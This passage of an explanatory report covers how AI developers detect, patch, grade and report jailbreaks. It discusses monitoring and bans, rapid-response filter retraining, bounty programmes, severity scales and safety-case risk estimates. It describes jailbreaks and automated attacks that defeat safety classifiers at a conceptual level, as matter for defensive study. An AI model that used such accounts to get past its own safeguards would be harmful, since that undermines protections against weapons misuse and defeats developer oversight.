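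Monitoring after release adds a different kind of protection, because the company can detect failed attacks and ban the accounts behind them. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% chance of a ban, and the attacker needs 500 failures to find a jailbreak. The chance of keeping one account throughout is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. An attacker who can replace accounts would expect to lose about five, so the protection depends on how hard new accounts are to get. Monitoring does very little against someone who already has a jailbreak that works on the first try.

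There is little public evidence on monitoring. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said it had shut down several possible efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. If that is accurate, the company catches some dangerous use, but such reports include only what it noticed, so they can't show what share of misuse it catches.

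### Repairing a safeguard quickly

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers should put more effort into blocking new jailbreaks soon after they appear. They used a language model to write many variations on a few examples of a new attack, then retrained an input filter on them. With only one example of each type of jailbreak, the best version of the filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same type and more than 15-fold for less similar variants.

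Those reductions would lower a 48% success rate to 0.2% and 3.2%. At 3.2%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Rapid response should therefore work well against people who copy a published jailbreak, but much less well against someone willing to keep changing it. OpenAI's rounds of repairs before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol fit this pattern.

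Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 as unusually open. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can also tell other affected companies.

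Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they accept only selected participants, who must agree to keep their findings secret. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

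Companies can also learn from each other's failures. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this channel, since the agreement alone is weak evidence that they do.

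Every repair risks blocking more innocent users, as happened when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations. In ten million conversations, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks and flags about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If ten further patches each added as many false alarms, the filter would flag about 110,000 innocent conversations. A developer can reduce the problem by later retraining the filter on harmless requests it wrongly blocked, but this takes longer than an emergency patch.

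### Grading jailbreaks by severity

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to help teams decide which jailbreak reports to deal with first. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

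The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the fullest account, calls the two documents strikingly similar.

| Anthropic's axis | What it measures | Forum's axis | Forum's lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | 0: no further than existing tools; 3: about as far as the model without safeguards |
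| Breadth of capability gain | How many tasks or targets it works on | Capability scope | 0: one action or target; 3: at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Ease of deployment | 0: an expert has to steer it; 3: a novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Ease of discovery | 0: needs heavy spending, special access or infrastructure; 3: anyone can look it up |

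Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a standard database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, to show that a jailbreak's severity rating depends on the date. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as serious. If a model found the same flaw today, the attacker's capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

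This moving baseline helps a company focus its effort where it makes the most difference. But it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the score of a jailbreak at another. If attackers can easily get the same help from a rival's model, a jailbreak that unlocks that help on a better-protected model earns no points for capability gain, even though the help is just as dangerous.

The score also depends on what the tester asked the model to do. Amazon's results with Fable 5 would apparently rate CJS-0 under this draft, since weaker models could reproduce them. The same technique might rate higher if it worked on harder flaws, but there is no public evidence that anyone has tried this.

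The Forum changed the structure. It scores each axis from 0 to 3 and groups the axes in pairs, with the first two measuring severity and the last two likelihood. Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the final rating. In Anthropic's draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if a technique exposes a new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is possible soon. The Forum's version should do more to stop a harmless but famous jailbreak from getting a high rating. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum adds that a jailbreak with a zero still needs attention through ordinary policies and security ratings.

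0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a very different formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it adapts to + 0.3 × quality of the output)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has an average output quality of 80%. It scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula has no term for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak for finding Log4Shell wouldn't lose points because scanners could now find it too. The two approaches could therefore rank the same jailbreaks in opposite orders.

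A severity scale is useful only if different people give the same jailbreak roughly the same score. The Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, it advises against relying on the scores.

### From hours of testing to an estimate of risk

A severity score describes one jailbreak, but a company also has to decide whether the whole product is safe enough to offer. It can justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps towards one. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence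 and the plan are enough.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays a red team to estimate how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. The developer then uses the estimate to model how many would-be attackers that effort would deter, and keeps updating the result while the product is in use.

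A much simpler calculation shows the idea:

extra attacks per year = people who would try × share willing to make the effort × added chance that each succeeds

Suppose 200 people a year want to use the model for an attack, and its help would add 0.1 percentage points to each person's chance of success. The red team needs 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and the developer estimates that 5% of the 200 would keep trying that long. The model would then add 200 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one a century. The developer's limit is 0.02 a year, so the case passes.

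Suppose someone then invents an automated attack like the one the UK institute announced in February 2026, which beat classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human effort. If the attack cuts the work to two hours, and 60% of would-be attackers would spend that long, the estimate rises to 200 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.12, six times the limit. The case fails because its figure for effort is wrong, even though the model is no more capable than before.

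If the developer blocks the attack within five days and the effort returns to 100 hours, the average over the year is about 0.0115, still within the limit. But if the program can find another jailbreak after every patch, the effort stays at two hours, and the developer has to do something else, such as checking customers' identities so that fewer attackers get access, or withdrawing the model until it has a better safeguard.

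The developer can use the same formula to decide in advance what would reopen the case. Here, the estimate reaches the limit when 10% of would-be attackers are willing to make the effort, so any jailbreak easy enough to attract more than 10% should trigger a review. The developer should also review the case if a working method is published, if there are signs that more people are trying, or if an upgrade makes the model more useful to an attacker.

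The risk estimates are weak because nobody can count the people who would attempt an attack. If there were 2,000 instead of 200, the original estimate would already have been five times the limit. If the developer is right about how many people give up, the new attack raises the estimated risk 12-fold. This comparison is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the number of attackers. The example safety case shows how to connect red-teaming results to a decision, but its developer is imaginary, so it doesn't test whether the estimates match real misuse.

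### When developers grade their own failures

All of this depends on someone judging how serious a break is, usually the company whose safeguard failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have good reason to understate the problem, because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing and because a written record of known risks could help someone sue them for negligence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to make repairs. Gleave has an interest too, since FAR.AI would probably benefit from more outside testing.

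The objection matters in the Fable 5 dispute because Anthropic itself graded the reported jailbreaks as minor, and outsiders had to rely on the company for much of the evidence.

A company can fairly argue that it is in the best position to judge because it has the logs, can run the model without safeguards for comparison, and can't publish a working jailbreak for everyone to grade. Under Anthropic's draft scale, assessors also can't lower a calculated score, but that rule gives limited protection if the company chooses the four scores used in the calculation.

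Government testing could provide an independent check. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and says it will share new safeguards for independent testing after significant jailbreaks. But in September 2026 CBS News reported that the government's framework for testing models was still confidential, and that neither side had to publish the results or say whether a company had taken part.

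Private evaluators publish more, but they often work for the companies they assess. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, controls the findings and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also does private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Reassuringly, an Nvidia model had the worst result for prompt injection.

Companies have good reason to limit who sees a jailbreak, but an independent expert could grade it under a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to such an expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in its public statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since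 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but developers can still choose whether to respond.
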